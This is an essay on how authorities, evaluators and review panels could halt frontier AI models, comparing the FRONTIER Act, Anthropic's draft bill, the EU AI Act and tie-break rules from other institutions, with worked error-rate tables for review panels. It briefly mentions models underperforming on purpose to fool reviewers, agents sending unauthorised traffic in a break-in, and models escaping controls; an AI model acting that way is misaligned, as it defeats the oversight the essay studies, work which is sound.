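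Hashim's other main objection was that the draft made a model much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would. Both bills set the same harm thresholds, so the difference is mostly procedural. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model can plan and carry out attacks on hospital networks on its own. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could have the model shut off that evening and defend the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would first have to turn the report into a court filing and find experts willing to swear to it, and the company's lawyers would presumably contest both. The model could stay on meanwhile. Federal judges sometimes issue temporary orders within hours in other kinds of cases, but it is unclear whether the draft would let them do so here.

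Most of the case for having a judge decide comes from Anthropic's own experience. The officials who shut down Fable 5 belonged to an administration that was already fighting the company in court over another matter, and they never published a standard for the repair. A judge with a permanent appointment has less reason to punish or favour a developer and must usually give reasons. I think this is a good argument for having a judge review a halt soon after it starts, but a weaker one for leaving a possibly dangerous model on until the judge has ruled. A mistaken halt of a few days loses the company some sales, but people could die if a necessary halt is delayed.

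Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than rival laboratories had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry" and objected that it would override state laws, with wording that seemed meant to stop states from blocking dangerous deployments. thezvi found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and weaker in others, but doubted that it was better than passing nothing because it would displace so much state law.

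Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. As Stanciuc reports it, that promise doesn't cover the court procedure or the unlicensed evaluators, Hashim's main complaints. Amodei also replied publicly to Calvin. According to thezvi's summary, he accepted that the company could have handled the draft better and pointed out that he had called in June for the government to have the power to block releases, when that was much less popular. He was right about June, but the criticism in October was about how hard the draft made that power to use.

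### Amodei's principles and the officials' own checks

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published the essay announcing the delay to Anthropic's next model, which also sets out five principles for legislation. According to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents these principles as the minimum for an effective law and opposes broad preemption of state laws.

The principles go further than the October draft. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei's call for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license. That would address the complaint about evaluators who certify themselves. He also wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside the companies. The most important change is that authorities would block the training or release of a model that reached certain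 capability thresholds if its safety and security hadn't improved to match.

That test can apply much earlier than a test of imminent harm. Suppose a company finds halfway through training that its model can design a dangerous virus. Nobody outside the company has access, so it would be hard to argue that more than 50 deaths are imminent, and the FRONTIER Act might not allow a halt. But if the company's security is poor, the danger grows with every week of training, because a thief could copy the model. Under Amodei's principle, an authority could stop the training until the company improved its security. The drawback is that officials would have more discretion. A law would have to define how much security "corresponds" to a given capability, and officials could stop far more models for inadequate security than for imminent disaster.

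Amodei also wants a legal limit on how quickly a company can use one model to build the next. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. This power matters more than the initial length of the wait, because repeated extensions would amount to a halt on a company's automated research. A law would therefore need to cap the number of extensions or require a new finding for each, as the FRONTIER Act does for renewals.

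Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He called the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He also thinks that regulating laboratories that can afford armies of lawyers lets them write the rules and keep others out. He has an interest in saying so as the head of a start-up, but the June shutdown lends some support to his first point. An official with broad power and no published standard can halt a model for bad reasons, or threaten to halt it to win an unrelated concession.

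Le Pogam's objection is a better argument for limiting the official's power than for withholding it, since without it the decision to shut a model off rests with the company's chief executive, whom outsiders can check even less. The FRONTIER Act has several of the obvious limits. Orders expire, and the Secretary has to state his reasons and the conditions for release, send Congress a copy within three days, and publish final orders, though he can redact them. A determined Secretary could still keep a model off for several weeks on weak evidence, but these limits would make it harder for him to do so quietly.

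His second point applies less well to these designs. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a verifier, and most start-ups are far below those thresholds. A company trying to catch up with the leaders would eventually become subject to these duties, but by then it could also afford lawyers.

### What the European Commission can already do

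The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began to apply. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

- Article 88 makes the Commission the sole enforcer of the rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office does the work.
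- Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor developers. Companies that build products on a model can complain to it that the developer has broken the rules.
- Article 90 lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.
- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from the developer.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can require access through the model's ordinary interface or to its source code, and can appoint outside experts.
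- Article 93 lets it request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.
- Article 94 gives the developer procedural rights, including the right to know the grounds for a measure and normally to comment before it takes effect.
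- Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer that ignores a "request" under Article 93 risks a fine under Article 101, which could be €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. A developer can challenge a binding Commission decision in the EU's courts, generally within two months, but the decision stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it.

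The Commission doesn't have to show that a disaster is imminent, so it can act earlier than the American Secretary could under the FRONTIER Act. In an emergency, though, it would probably be slower. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting any measures, and if the developer offers to fix the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case. Even if the Commission skips the dialogue, the AI Act has no equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's provisional order, which lasts a short time and must be replaced by a deadline, and a withdrawal under the AI Act has no fixed end.

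It would also remove the model only from the EU market, so a company in California could keep training it and selling it elsewhere. Scholars disagree about how far the Act covers a company's own use of a model, and the last power in Article 93 is worded for products on the market. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exempts a developer's model from the rules when it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. An automated research system inside a laboratory might qualify, at least until it produced something the company sold.

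There is no well-known case of the Commission restricting or withdrawing a model under Article 93, and the power was less than four months old when Amodei's November essay appeared. GPT-6 Astra was an obvious early candidate for an evaluation under Article 92, because OpenAI had rated it Critical for cyber risk in September. It is unclear whether the AI Office carried one out. The possibility of a halt may still give the AI Office some leverage in private talks with developers, but outsiders can't measure that leverage.

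The table compares the European law with the American proposals.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's November principles | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must show | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures, with fewer qualifying causes | A dangerous capability without matching safeguards | A breach of duty or a serious systemic risk |
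| Who can ask for a halt | A licensed verifier refers; the Secretary can also act alone | Commerce Department, which evaluators must alert | Unclear | Scientific panel can alert the AI Office |
| Who orders it | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge in Washington, D.C. | Public authorities | European Commission |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then 90, renewable | Unclear | Unclear | No fixed limit |
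| How the company appeals | Hearing in the department, then federal court | Unclear | Unclear | EU courts |
| Whether it covers internal use | Yes | Apparently | Yes | Disputed |

### Evaluators who can look but not stop

While these laws were under discussion, some developers offered outsiders access instead. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company permanently, with employee-level access, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Ordinary outside testers usually see a nearly finished model for a few weeks. An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and talk to the engineers, and might learn that a team had dropped an awkward test, which a published report would probably not mention.

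METR did something similar on a smaller scale. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview staff, and they estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. This was valuable information for anyone worried about the pace of development, and Anthropic might not have volunteered it in that form. A few weeks later, Amodei announced that he had postponed the next model's training. METR had no power to order that delay or to stop him from going ahead with the training.

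Rosenbacke and colleagues centre their argument on this gap. They distinguish the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and point out that these belong to different people with no structure connecting them. Amodei had cited bank supervision as a model for his embedded evaluators, but Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that his plan leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank can't punish its supervisor by refusing to pay. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, in steps both sides know in advance, and can finally act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. A desk, a pass and even the right to publish don't give an evaluator that financial independence, agreed sequence of steps or power to act.

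One proposal would replace the evaluator with a supervisor, an independent team that works inside each laboratory and can halt any action on a short, published list. The list might include training runs above a stated amount of compute, releases above a stated capability level, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. An independent body would pay the team from a common fund supported by all the participating laboratories. The team would take a concern first to a designated senior manager, then, if it remained unresolved, to the board and finally to the independent body. Each would have a deadline. One person on the team would hold the power to halt an action and would not report to the laboratory's chief executive.

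A contract could create this power without waiting for Congress, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic will need a contract with its evaluators anyway. They compare the arrangement to the New York clearing house, an association of banks. Before the United States had a central bank, the association examined its own members and could suspend or expel those that failed. Legislation later took over the task. An AI laboratory's supervisor would have less leverage than the clearing house, because a bank that left lost something its business needed, while a laboratory that let its contract lapse would lose mainly some goodwill.

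They anticipate that such a contract could fail in several ways. Exceptions might grow to cover the parts of the company that matter, or the list of actions might be so narrow that nothing ever falls under it. The company might choose who joins the team and end the contract if it dislikes the result. They judge independence by who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. A supervisor can also fail to use the formal powers it has. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

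An evaluator may not need the power to stop a model if someone else has it and responds quickly. The FRONTIER Act, for example, has private verifiers look for danger and the Secretary decide what to do. One advantage is that a public official halts the model, so Congress can summon that official and a court can review the decision. A company may also speak more openly to an evaluator who can't shut down its model. But evidence gets lost or simplified as it passes between people. In June, senior officials ordered a shutdown based on a finding that they and Anthropic described quite differently. A supervisor who had watched the tests might have settled within a day which description was right.

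A supervisor might also halt deployments too often. She would be blamed for a disaster she had allowed, but would lose nothing if she delayed a useful medical model by two months. The proposal covers her protection from the company more fully than the harm her mistakes could do to the company. A contract could require her to give written reasons within a day and let the independent body overrule her within a week. Those terms would bring the proposal closer to the FRONTIER Act's limits on the Secretary.

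Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for much less as a first step. They want each laboratory to publish who can stop a system and who can override that person. A proper answer contains a name, a date, a number that others can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A laboratory that has never stopped anything should say so. To support starting small, they review fifty older mechanisms, such as the referee and the second signature, and find that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. If the list consists mainly of mechanisms that lasted, it doesn't show how many small beginnings failed, but publication would take so little effort that it is worth trying anyway.

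Rosenbacke and colleagues also want laboratories to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. If building speeds up and checking doesn't, unresolved problems accumulate across generations. Each company would set in advance what reviewers must finish before the next step begins. The supervisor would record both times, since a company could improve its figures by reporting a late start to building. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a longer review isn't necessarily a better one, so the figures would serve as a warning sign rather than a measure of safety.

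The break-in at Hugging Face shows why time matters even for an outsider with full authority. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A supervisor with the power to stop the agents would have had two months to act only if she had understood the early signs better than the company's engineers did.

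## Settling disagreement: votes, tie-breaks and what holds meanwhile

People with the power to stop a model may interpret the same test results differently. Anthropic and the US government held three calls about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, reached no agreement and had no rule for what to do next. A protocol should prevent this with a tie-breaking rule to settle the dispute and an interim rule that applies until it is settled. Lawmakers have written both kinds of rule for disputes over whether a president can serve, which electoral votes count, and whether an outbreak is an international emergency.

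### A president who insists he is fit

The Heritage Foundation's *Presidential Succession* points out that the original US Constitution provided for a president's "inability" to do the job but left the meaning of that word unclear. Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, ratified in 1967, specifies who decides whether a president is unable to serve, how quickly, and who holds power in the meantime, but it still doesn't define inability.

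The vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments can declare in writing that the president is unable to serve. Congress may by law give the department heads' role to another body, according to a Heritage Foundation essay. The vice president becomes Acting President at once, without a hearing or a vote in Congress. The president can then reply in writing that he is able to serve. He regains his powers if the vice president and the department heads don't contest his reply within four days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment*.

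If they do contest it, Congress decides. Under the official text printed by GPO (2017), the US government's publishing office, Congress has 48 hours to assemble if it isn't in session, and then 21 days to decide. The vice president stays in charge only if two-thirds of both houses find the president unable to serve, and "otherwise, the President shall resume" his powers. Suppose the president sends his reply on 1 March while Congress is away. His opponents have until 5 March to contest it, and Congress must then assemble by 7 March and has until 28 March to decide.

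If Congress deadlocks or never votes, the president returns, so the vice president, who holds power during the dispute, can't keep it by delaying. When every senator votes, 34 of the 100 can bring the president back, even if the whole House of Representatives is against him.

An AI protocol could copy that pairing, so that whoever benefits from the interim rule loses if the deadline passes. For example, a head of safety could take a model offline immediately, but her halt would lapse after ten days unless a review panel confirmed it. The FRONTIER Act would treat the Commerce Secretary's provisional orders similarly.

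The amendment also ensures that someone is always doing the president's job. A developer can do something similar by keeping an older model ready to take over from a halted one. Anthropic did this on a smaller scale when it had Opus 4.8 answer requests that Fable's safeguards blocked. A halt is easier to order when customers get a somewhat worse service during the dispute rather than none.

Other parts of Section 4 would be poor models. The two-thirds requirement protects an elected president, and there is no comparable reason to give an unreleased AI model the benefit of the doubt. The president appoints the department heads and can dismiss them, so they are in much the same position as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. If Congress wrongly restores a president, the vice president can start the process again, but a developer that wrongly publishes a model's weights can't get them back. Twenty-seven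 days is also too long to argue about agents that are attacking someone's network, though the immediate transfer of power would cover the first hours.

There is little experience to learn from, because nobody invoked Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment in its first fifty years. Presidents have used Section 3, which lets them hand over power voluntarily, but those transfers don't test the rules for a president who refuses to step aside. The Congressional Research Service lists George W. Bush in 2002 and 2007 and Joe Biden in 2021, each of whom handed over power for a few hours while under anaesthetic for a routine medical procedure.

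### One certificate and a high bar for objections

Voters in each US state choose electors, who elect the president, and Congress counts the electors' votes in January. The Electoral Count Act of 1887 governed that count for 135 years and allowed disputes to arise in several ways. More than one official could send Congress a list of a state's electors, a problem the Office of Senator Collins' *One Pager on Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022* gives as a reason for the 2022 reform. One senator and one representative could force both houses to stop and debate a state's votes. According to Protect Democracy's *Understanding the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022*, the 1887 act gave the federal courts no explicit role in disputes over the appointment of electors.

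In January 2021, members of Congress forced debates over Arizona's and Pennsylvania's electoral votes, and President Trump pressed Vice President Mike Pence, who presided over the count, to reject some states' votes. The Cato Institute (2022) urged Congress not to rely on the 1887 law for another election. It argued that the Constitution already settles most of what happens in the count, and that the purpose of a statute is "to specify the necessary details for avoiding ambiguities".

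Congress replaced the law that December. The new rules, in the U.S. Code's *Presidential Elections and Vacancies* (2023), require the governor to certify a state's electors, unless state law in force on election day expressly gives the task to another executive official. Whoever certifies the electors must sign the certificate at least six days before they meet. Congress must treat that certificate as conclusive unless another, issued under a court order before the meeting, replaces it.

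A candidate with a federal claim about the certificate can take it to a panel of two appeals judges and one trial judge. Protect Democracy notes that Congress dropped the five days' notice normally required for such panels. The Supreme Court can then review the panel's judgment directly, on a schedule meant to end by the day before the electors meet. In 2028 the governors must certify by 13 December and the electors meet on 19 December, so a challenge to a last-minute certificate would have to go through both courts by 18 December.

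Objecting to a state's electoral votes in Congress has become much harder. An objection needs the signatures of a fifth of each house, which is 20 senators and 87 representatives when every seat is filled. It must claim either that the electors were not lawfully certified or that an elector's vote was not "regularly given". Each house has two hours to debate all the objections to a state's votes, and the votes count unless both houses uphold an objection. The vice president has only "ministerial duties" and cannot settle disputes alone. Nobody objected when Congress first used these rules in January 2025, but that wasn't a hard test because the losing candidate had conceded.

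For an AI model, a single official could sign a clearance that stands unless a named body overturns it by a fixed date. Anthropic had nothing this firm to rely on when it launched Fable 5. The rules could also limit objections to listed grounds, such as testers having used the wrong version of the model or left out a failed test.

The statute also refers to state laws "enacted prior to election day", which stops a state legislature from changing the rules once it has seen the result. An AI protocol could similarly fix the version of the framework that applies to a model on the day testing starts, with any later version applying only to the next model. This would have kept OpenAI's rewriting of its framework separate from its decisions about GPT-6 Astra.

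Another provision lowers the number of votes needed for a majority if a state fails to appoint some of its electors. A review panel also needs a rule for missing votes. If two of five reviewers withdraw because of conflicts of interest and the others vote two to one to halt, the two votes are a majority of the remaining reviewers but not of the full panel. The protocol has to specify which total to use.

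Conclusive certificates make sense for elections because officials are mostly adding up votes already cast, and a court can compare the certificate with the count. Deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough requires judgement, so the body reviewing the clearance would need to examine the evidence as well as the signature. That evidence may include a working attack, which a court couldn't safely discuss in an open hearing. An election also produces a losing candidate with a strong reason to sue, but the people a dangerous model would harm may not know it exists, so someone else needs the right to challenge the clearance for them.

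Congress's requirement that an objection have many signatures is also a poor fit for AI deployments. It makes sense in Congress because members can win attention and donations with a hopeless objection. An engineer who reports a danger in her employer's product usually gains nothing by it, and she may be the only person who has seen the problem.

### Nine against six

Under the International Health Regulations, one person, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", after hearing from a committee of experts. On 23 June 2022 the committee advised against declaring one for mpox, a relative of smallpox then called monkeypox. It also listed nine considerations for judging later whether the outbreak had become more serious.

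The committee met again on 21 July. Its report (WHO, 2022) records that two of the nine considerations had changed significantly: more countries had reported their first cases, and cases had risen in parts of West and Central Africa. The list included no rule on how many considerations had to change, or by how much, before the advice should change. Fifteen of the 16 members took part in the seven-hour meeting and could not agree.

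Two days later the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency anyway. In a press conference transcribed by WHO (2022), he said that reported cases had risen from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 since the first meeting. He said that members were eleven to three against a declaration in June and nine to six against in July. "I then had to act as a tie-breaker," he explained. Kai Kupferschmidt of the journal Science suggested that this was the first such declaration under the 2005 regulations without the committee's recommendation. Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, agreed, but argued that Tedros hadn't gone against the committee, because it had reached no consensus.

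Nine to six isn't a tie, so by calling himself a tie-breaker Tedros made his decision sound less like an override than it was. He did have the authority to decide, because the committee's advice is only one of five things the regulations require him to consider. An AI protocol should define when a panel is split. It might require a chief executive to follow any view shared by two-thirds of the advisers and leave closer cases to her. Under that rule, the committee's view in June would have been binding, because 11 of 14 members (79 percent) agreed. In July only 9 of 15 (60 percent) did, so Tedros would have been free to choose.

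Some members who opposed a declaration pointed to the low severity of the disease and to signs that cases were levelling off in some countries. Opponents also feared the effects of a declaration itself, which they thought would stigmatise gay and bisexual men, who made up most of the known patients outside Africa, and create needless demand for vaccines. The regulations define an emergency by the event, which must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through international spread and potentially need a coordinated response. A member could therefore have thought that mpox met the definition and still opposed declaring an emergency.

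If a panel votes only once on whether to halt an AI model, nobody can tell whether a majority for release thought the model was safe or thought it was dangerous but worth the risk. The panel can avoid this confusion by voting twice, first on whether the model meets the written criteria for danger and then on whether to halt it.

WHO also found a reasonable compromise on secrecy. Committee members had to keep their discussions confidential, but WHO published the arguments on each side without naming who made them, and Tedros said how many members took each side. A developer could do the same for a release decision and leave out any details that would help an attacker.

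Member states have since amended the regulations, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025 (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*). According to the South Centre (2025), the amendments bind every state that neither rejected them nor entered a reservation by July 2025, so a government that hadn't decided by then accepted them by default. The United States and a few other countries rejected them.

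The amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), still leaves the determination to the Director-General. It adds a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that meets four conditions. The disease must be spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial disruption, or be at high risk of each, and it must require rapid international action. Because high risk is enough for the first three conditions, WHO can act on a forecast. An AI protocol would also need to allow this for harms that nobody can wait to observe.

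A country where an outbreak begins can't delay a declaration by prolonging the talks. If the country and the Director-General don't agree within 48 hours on whether there is an emergency, the matter goes to the committee procedure. His recommendations expire after three months unless he renews them. A developer and a regulator could set a similar limit on their discussions, though 48 hours may be too long when a model is already causing damage.

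WHO's arrangement resembles OpenAI's in that a panel advises and one person decides. Tedros, who had no product to sell, used that freedom to be more cautious than most of his advisers, but a chief executive with a launch date might use it to be less cautious. It would be safer to let her halt a model the panel has cleared but not release one it has rejected. WHO's declaration also carried less force than a halt, because the Director-General's recommendations aren't binding, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. A mistaken declaration therefore does not by itself close a border or shut down a business.

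### How many objections should stop a model

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes voting rules for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people in every cognitive field. A board of technical experts would need only a simple majority for reversible decisions, such as approving a new test method. It would need a supermajority to let staff start using a new model or to resume training after a pause. The paper doesn't specify the board's size or the supermajority threshold, both of which affect how often the board would make mistakes.

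Suppose five reviewers examine each model, and a single objection stops its release. Each reviewer misses 30 percent of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe ones, and their errors are independent. A dangerous model gets through only if all five miss it, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. But the panel also stops 41 percent of safe models (1 − 0.9⁵), because one mistaken objection is enough.

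Under majority vote, a dangerous model gets through if at least three of the five reviewers miss the danger. The probabilities that exactly three, four or five miss it are 13.2, 2.8 and 0.2 percent, for a total of 16.3 percent (figures are rounded). The panel wrongly stops a safe model 0.9 percent of the time. The table gives the results for every possible rule.

| Objections needed to halt | Approvals needed to release | Dangerous models missed | Safe models halted |
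|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.24% | 41% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 16.3% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 47.2% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 1 | 83.2% | 0.001% |

In a panel of five, a two-thirds majority means four votes. If release needs four votes, two objections are enough to stop a model, and the panel misses 3.1 percent of dangerous ones. If a halt needs four votes, as it would under a rule copied from the 25th Amendment, the panel misses nearly half. American law also requires two-thirds votes for some bank rescues, where the supermajority restrains an unusual act. A protocol that requires only "a supermajority" doesn't specify whether the unusual act is releasing a model or halting it.

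The best rule depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose that one in ten models reaching the panel is dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model is three times as bad as halting a safe one, majority vote minimizes expected harm. Once the ratio passes about five, it is better to halt on two objections, and above about a hundred, on one. The ratio could easily be above a hundred for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, but probably isn't for one that sometimes exposes customers' email addresses.

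On these assumptions, a lone objection is weak evidence. If four reviewers find nothing and one objects, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 1 percent, down from 10 percent before the review. If two of the five object, it is 17 percent, and if three do, 81 percent. Letting one reviewer stop a model therefore makes sense only if the possible harm is enormous or that reviewer knows something the others don't.

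A common compromise lets one reviewer order a short pause, after which the whole panel votes. If the same five people vote on the same evidence, the pause does not improve accuracy, and the majority vote will still miss 16.3 percent of dangerous models. The pause helps only if somebody uses it to run another test or if the objector can show the others what she found. The protocol should therefore require new evidence, or at least an answer to the objection, before the vote.

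### Blind spots the reviewers share

The 0.24 percent figure depends heavily on reviewers making mistakes independently, but reviewers of AI models can make the same mistakes for many reasons. They may all rely on the developer's tests, read the same AI-written summary or examine a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. A model that performs badly on purpose could also fool all of them.

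Suppose that in one dangerous model out of ten, something hides the danger from the entire panel, and each reviewer misses 22 percent of the other dangerous models. Each reviewer still misses about 30 percent overall, so checking them individually would show no difference, but the panel does much worse than it would if reviewers missed models independently.

| Objections needed to halt | Dangerous models missed, independent errors | Dangerous models missed, shared blind spot | Safe models halted |
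|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 10.0% | 41% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 10.9% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 16.9% | 0.9% |

With the shared blind spot, a single veto misses about 40 times as many dangerous models as before. It misses only slightly fewer than the two-objection rule does, and it stops five times as many safe models. Adding reviewers doesn't help much, because a hundred people with that blind spot would still miss the same tenth of dangerous models. If the reviewers' errors were identical, the panel would do no better than one person under any voting rule, missing 30 percent of dangerous models and stopping 10 percent of safe ones.

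Changing how one reviewer works helps much more. Suppose one of the five uses methods that avoid the blind spot, perhaps by studying the model's internal workings instead of its answers, and misses 22 percent of each kind of dangerous model. Under a two-objection rule, she can't stop a model whose danger is hidden from the other four, because none of them will second her objection. But if she can halt a model alone while the other four need two objections between them, the panel misses 3.0 percent of dangerous models and stops 15 percent of safe ones.

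These error rates are made up. A developer would have to estimate a real panel's rates, and could do so by including some models with planted dangers among those it sends for review. It should record which reviewers miss each danger, because their individual scores wouldn't show whether they miss the same ones. It should also choose the panel before any dispute, as the derivatives industry does with its determinations committees, so that neither side can pick reviewers whose views it already knows.

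A developer may reasonably object that a lone specialist with a veto could block models out of excessive caution. The 15 percent figure holds only if she objects to safe models no more often than her colleagues do. The developer could limit her veto to a few weeks and let the full panel end it once someone has repeated her tests. If the panel decided by majority vote from the start, her colleagues could outvote her on dangers that only her methods can detect.

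### Whether the model runs during the dispute

The model has to be on, off or restricted while the panel decides. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Keeping a safe model off costs its users and developer $2 million a day, and leaving a dangerous one on causes $30 million of damage a day. The expected cost of keeping the model off is then $1.8 million a day, compared with $3 million for leaving it on. If the chance of danger were 5 percent, leaving it on would cost less, at $1.5 million a day compared with $1.9 million.

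Restricting the model can cost less than either leaving it on or switching it off. If a restriction removes 80 percent of the danger and 20 percent of the benefit, the expected cost at the original 10 percent is $960,000 a day. But if it removes only half of each, the expected cost is $2.4 million a day, which is more than switching the model off would cost. A protocol should therefore list restrictions that testers have already tried, such as blocking security work or allowing access only to vetted customers, so that officials and executives don't have to invent them during a dispute.

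The interim rule also affects how fast people work.

| Interim rule | Cost of a wrong guess | Who has a reason to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Off until cleared | Users lose a safe model | Opponents of release, including competitors |
| On until stopped | A dangerous model keeps doing harm | The developer |
| Restricted meanwhile | Users lose some uses, and some danger remains | Whichever side finds the restriction easier to live with |

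While Fable 5 was off, delay hurt only Anthropic. If the model had stayed on until the government proved its case, Anthropic would have had reason to answer questions slowly and contest every finding. Restricting a model without shutting it off gives both sides some reason to settle the dispute, but the restriction can become permanent through neglect if, for example, the developer loses only a few small customers.

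Hastings-Woodhouse would require a model's builders to present a safety case before training begins, before staff use the model and before it gets access to more systems. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is acceptably safe. Each step would wait until it was cleared, and work would stop if the builders couldn't make the case. She concedes that a watertight case may be impossible for very advanced models before anyone trains them, and concludes that pauses are likely.

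That position is defensible if the danger is as great as she fears, but it makes the standard of proof extremely important. A reviewer who wants no more advanced AI could insist on a watertight case. The standard has to be one that a safe model could meet, because otherwise the interim rule becomes a ban that nobody voted for.

For problems that appear during training, Hastings-Woodhouse would let any worried staff member, however junior, trigger an immediate halt through a designated colleague. That person might have to justify the request in writing within an hour, and a credible threat would go to the board a few hours later. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Toyota similarly lets any production-line worker stop the line. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse this power and offers a weaker version in which staff may only request a pause. An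 hour's interruption seems acceptable for the sake of a quick response, but the lost time could add up over repeated halts, so the designated colleague should record who asked for each one and why.

Deadlines keep a temporary halt from lasting indefinitely, but the side that wins by default when time runs out may try to stall. If a restriction lapsed after ten days, the developer could take nine of them to hand over the test records. The ten days should therefore begin only when the reviewers have everything on an agreed list of evidence. If the reviewers still don't decide in time, the restriction could reasonably lapse for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off again. Letting the restriction lapse wouldn't be safe for a model that had shown signs of escaping its controls, because the developer might no longer be able to switch it off.

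Publishing a model's weights needs a stricter rule, because no later decision can undo it. The developer should keep the weights private until the panel clears them. If the panel never answers, the developer could ask for a replacement panel, but it shouldn't be able to treat silence as permission.

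## Allowing overrides and emergency stops

Suppose a company has halted a model that a hospital under attack needs. If the protocol allows no exceptions, the chief executive must either refuse the hospital or break the rules. She will probably break them, perhaps in a phone call that leaves no record and sets no time limit. Her staff then learn that she will break the protocol under pressure, which makes the next breach easier. The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 also had no such exception, and officials took two weeks to create one.

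If an executive who wants to launch a system can cancel a halt with a signature and no explanation, staff will stop taking halts seriously. Some companies' policies contain a loose override that lets them relax safeguards when a rival lacks them. A workable override has to be available in an emergency but require enough votes, paperwork and later review that nobody uses it for convenience. American bank regulators have worked under rules like this since 1991.

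### A deadline for closing failing banks

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American supervisors let many failing lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded with prompt corrective action, which ties a supervisor's duties to a bank's capital, the owners' stake in the bank. The rules, in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, become stricter as capital shrinks.

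| Category | Main consequences |
|---|---|
| Well or adequately capitalised | The bank may not pay a dividend that would take it below the required minimum |
| Undercapitalised | The bank must submit a recovery plan, generally within 45 days, and faces limits on growth and new business |
| Significantly undercapitalised | The supervisor must act, for example by forcing a sale of shares or dismissing managers |
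| Critically undercapitalised | The supervisor must appoint a receiver within 90 days or document a better course |

A receiver takes control of a bank to sell it or wind it up. Supervisors set the exact capital levels, but the critical level can't be lower than 2 percent of the bank's assets. To avoid appointing a receiver, the supervisor needs written agreement from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays insured depositors when a bank fails. The supervisor must also document why another course would better serve the law's purpose of minimizing long-term losses to the insurance fund.

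If a bank becomes critically undercapitalised on 1 March, its supervisor has until 30 May to appoint a receiver or document an alternative. An alternative chosen on 30 May lapses in late August unless the supervisor makes a new determination. If the bank's average capital is still critically low in the quarter that begins 270 days after 1 March, a receiver must normally take over. The bank can avoid receivership only if it is solvent, is following its recovery plan, has sustainable profits or improving earnings, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of the supervising agency and the FDIC must also certify that they don't expect it to fail.

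Under these rules, a supervisor who wants to leave a failing bank open must explain why, and must do so again every 90 days. Supervisors have more freedom to be strict. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, they can treat a bank in an unsafe condition more harshly than its capital alone would require. An AI protocol could have the same asymmetry. A head of safety could use her own judgement to halt a model that had passed its tests, but nobody could keep a failed model running without a formal override.

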